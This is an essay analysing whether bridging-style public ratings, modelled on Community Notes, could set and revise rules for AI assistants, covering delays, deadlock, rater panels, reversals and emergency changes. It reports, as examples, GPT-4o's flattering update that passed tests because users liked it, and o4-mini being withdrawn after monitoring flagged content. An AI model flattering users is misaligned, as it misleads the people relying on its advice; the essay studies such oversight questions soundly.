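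Having people rate rules instead of answers could help, because someone who enjoys a compliment may still want an assistant that tells the truth. Anthropic's participants voted on rules, while OpenAI's ranked answers. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to do both and checking whether they favour answers that break the rules they voted for.

Rolling input might also have identified the problem sooner. If someone had proposed a rule against the new behaviour on Friday, and it had progressed as quickly as a typical successful note, it would have passed on Saturday, a day before OpenAI acted. This assumes people recognised the flattery as a problem within hours, which is doubtful given the favourable early tests.

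### A time budget for one rule change

The table below breaks down the time it takes for a single rule to go from a problem appearing to the assistant's behaviour changing. One column assumes that the developer changes the system prompt, and the other assumes that it trains the rule into the next model.

| Stage | New instruction | New training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 48 hours | 48 hours | Sourced: GPT-4o, from full release to Sunday |
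| Proposing a rule | 9 hours | 9 hours | Community Notes: difference between two medians |
| Gathering ratings | 6 hours | 6 hours | Community Notes: median from writing to helpful status |
| Hold | 3 hours | 3 hours | Sourced: X's maximum |
| Developer's decision | 24 hours | 16 days | First figure assumed; second sourced, from OpenAI's account of its public input to the revised Model Spec |
| Putting the rule into effect | 2 hours | 45 days | Both assumed; 45 days is the middle of OpenAI's range of zero to three months |
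| Total | 3.8 days | 64 days | |

Proposing, rating and holding the rule take 18 hours in total, which is about a fifth of the time needed for a new instruction but only about 1% of that needed for new training. The figure of 16 days for a decision is probably too low, because OpenAI had already reviewed the proposals when it published its account. The figure of 9 hours for a proposal may be too high, because on X it includes the time before a contributor comes across the post.

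Two of the figures could easily be much larger. With the mean delay for displayed notes (65.7 hours) instead of the medians, a new instruction would take almost six days, and the public stages would account for nearly half of that. Noticing a problem can also take weeks. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally lowered a setting that controls how long one of its models thinks before answering, and restored it 25 days later. If noticing took that long, the public stages' 18 hours would be only about 3% of the total.

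The stages can overlap as well. People can rate a proposal while the developer investigates, and engineers can prepare the new instruction before the ratings are in. The public stages would then add less than 18 hours, or nothing.

### Why a delay of hours may not matter

If a rule lasts for months, 18 hours is a small part of its life. The comparison with Community Notes also makes the delay look worse than it would be. After 18 hours most of a post's audience has gone, but people keep using an assistant, so a late rule still applies to every later conversation. With steady use, the loss is simply:

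share of benefit lost = delay / time the problem would otherwise have lasted

Suppose a problem would have lasted 62 days, the median gap between revisions of the Model Spec. An 18-hour delay would then lose about 1.2% of the benefit of fixing it, and even the mean delay for notes, plus the hold, would lose less than 5%. By this measure, cross-viewpoint rating is fast enough to keep most written rules current.

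The delay matters more for short problems. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions about two and a half days after the update had reached everyone, and another 18 hours would have lengthened that period by 30%. Some harm also happens at once. If someone quits a job because an assistant praised the idea, a rule adopted a few days later doesn't help them.

Rules about current events may be as urgent as notes. When the false rumour about Spencer Pratt's votes spread in Los Angeles, a rule on how assistants should discuss incomplete election results would have been most useful in the first few days. If people lose interest in such topics as quickly as they lose interest in posts, most of the rule's benefit is gone after 18 hours. A general rule written before the election, such as one requiring assistants to give the time of the latest official count, would avoid the delay.

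### Questions that never reach agreement

The median delays for Community Notes leave out the nine in ten notes that never appear. If a similar share of proposed rules failed, that would matter more than any delay. The same algorithm would leave a disputed rule undecided for as long as the disagreement lasted.

The public exercises suggest that many rules would pass. Anthropic found broad support for most statements, and OpenAI's participants largely agreed with the Model Spec on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They differed from it mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This does not show that participants disagreed with each other, but opposing camps are likely to form on these subjects, and OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

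Deadlock also affects an assistant differently from X. If contributors can't agree on a note, X shows nothing. An assistant asked about abortion has to answer or refuse, so it will follow whatever rule it already has. The camp that prefers the existing rule can keep it by rating every alternative "not helpful". Because the developer wrote that rule, the developer has a lasting influence over the questions that divide the public.

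Some rules might pass because they are vague. Almost everyone can approve of "Be honest", but OpenAI points out that this is not a complete decision procedure, and wants its rules to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language." A bridging algorithm, however, rewards agreeable language. The five values in the latest Model Spec are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Mowshowitz remarks that few people would disagree with them, but that they often conflict. They would probably do very well in a cross-viewpoint vote, but they don't settle what an assistant should do when honesty would cause harm.

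Asking people to rate concrete answers avoids vagueness but brings back the problem of flattery. A proposal could pair each rule with an example showing one answer that follows it and one that breaks it, as the Model Spec already does. The examples would have to cover hard cases, and Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the October revision because their answers are obvious for several reasons.

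Agreement doesn't guarantee a good rule, either. Ovadya and Thorburn share the Oversight Board's worry about prejudices that both sides hold, and add that approval is a poor guide where accuracy matters far more than mutual understanding. A rule about drug doses, for example, has to be medically correct regardless of who approves of it. They also cite arguments that conflict can drive social change, which a system that rewards agreement might slow down. On a moral question where opinion is shifting, the old rule would stay until enough people in both camps had changed their minds.

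It would also be hard to decide which camps count. X's algorithm places people along one scale, which works fairly well for American politics. People who disagree about an assistant may differ by age, religion, country or profession, and a single scale could make a rule look widely supported when one of these groups strongly opposes it. Ovadya and Thorburn list as an open question whether such measures are valid across countries.

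### Who would rate the dull rules

People rate behaviour they notice, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which would have attracted thousands of raters. But many important rules concern behaviour that few users see. For example, in September 2025 OpenAI added a principle that AI agents should limit the side effects of their actions and tell the user about them. In October 2026 it moved this principle from the level that nobody can override to one that users can. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but it is hard to imagine many volunteers rating it.

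A developer needs far fewer ratings than X does, which weakens this objection. Community Notes contributors proposed about 2,900 notes a day between November 2025 and August 2026, while a revision of the Model Spec might involve a few dozen changes. If 1,000 panel members each rated 34 proposals, the average per participant in Anthropic's exercise, they would produce 34,000 ratings. That would be enough to give almost 600 proposals 57 ratings each, the median for notes that X publishes.

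A developer could pay such a panel and assign the proposals at random, so that dull rules got as much attention as exciting ones. An urgent proposal would get 57 ratings if only 6% of the panel responded. Random selection would also make it harder for organised groups to take over the ratings with fake accounts, a risk that Ovadya and Thorburn expect any bridging algorithm to face.

New panel members would first have to rate a set of older proposals, because a bridging algorithm uses past ratings to estimate people's viewpoints and identify agreement between people with different viewpoints. The panel would also be less open than Community Notes, because most people could propose rules but not rate them. It could supply more ratings for a disputed rule, but those wouldn't resolve a deadlock between the two sides.

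### When a rule has to be reversed

About three in ten notes that X displays later lose their helpful status. If rules for AI assistants were also withdrawn after taking effect, each reversal would affect many more people than the removal of a note from one post. It would change the assistant a second time for every user, including businesses that had built products around the first change. OpenAI wants to be able to revise the Model Spec without making it an "unstable moving target".

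Suppose ten rules pass, and three later lose support because they were mistakes. Waiting three more days would have exposed all three. Adopting the rules at once gives the seven good ones three extra days each, or 21 days in total. If each bad rule stays in force for a week, there are also 21 days of bad rules. Adopting the rules at once is then worth the risk only if a bad rule does less harm in a day than a good one does good.

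Suppose the developer trained the rules into the model and needs 45 days to remove a bad one. The three bad rules then last 135 days in total, and the extra 21 days of good rules don't make up for that. A developer could therefore adopt a rule quickly as an instruction, which it can delete, and wait for more ratings before training it into a model.

The rate of three in ten may not apply to rules for AI assistants. Many notes seem to lose their status because partisan raters arrive after the notes are displayed, and a rule that loses support for this reason is not necessarily a mistake. Waiting should still help, because in the spring 2023 data half of the notes that lost their status did so within 15.5 hours.

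The GPT-4o update shows that a developer can sometimes reverse even a trained change within a day by going back to the previous model, but this also removes everything else in the update. OpenAI had combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and the freshness of the model's data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. If a company trains ten approved rules into one model and has to withdraw one of the rules, it must temporarily give up the other nine, override the bad rule with an instruction, or train again.

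### Acting before people agree

A developer could save time by adopting rules provisionally. When the first ratings from both sides are good, the developer adds the rule to the system prompt, and raters review it after two weeks. Early raters may be unrepresentative, as they often are on X, but others have time to respond before the review, and the developer can delete the rule if support falls.

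The objection is that a provisional rule still affects everyone while it lasts, and adopting it may change how people judge it, as displaying a note on X seems to do. Some users might come to accept a rule because they are used to it, while others might campaign against one they would otherwise have ignored. Neglect could keep a poor rule in place if rules stay unless people object, or end a good one if rules lapse unless people approve them again. A randomly selected panel would reduce both risks, since its members would have to look at the rule again.

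The developer could limit the harm by using provisional rules only for defaults, which the Model Spec lets users and developers change, and never for its firm limits. It could also try each rule on a small random share of users first, so that a bad rule reaches fewer people and its effects can be compared with everyone else's experience. But a flattering version of GPT-4o passed a similar test, because the test relied heavily on what users liked. A trial of a provisional rule would also need to measure something else, such as whether people still agreed with the assistant's advice a month later.

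In an emergency, even a provisional vote may take too long. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions the same day it recognised the problem. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring detected more flagged content. Only the company saw that warning, so the public could not have rated a rule about it.

Emergency powers let the company decide what counts as an emergency. OpenAI's judgement failed in April 2025, when it released the update despite its testers' doubts. A company might also restrict answers that embarrass it more quickly than behaviour that keeps people using its product. If it published every emergency change with the reason for it, outsiders could see such a pattern.

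The developer could go further and let each emergency change expire after two weeks unless people from both sides approved it. This would work for a change of tone but would be dangerous for a safeguard. If the developer blocked instructions for making a weapon and raters split, the block would end because one side withheld its approval. A safeguard would have to stay until both sides agreed to lift it. The developer could then keep any restriction in place indefinitely by calling it a safeguard, so someone outside the company would need the power to challenge that label.
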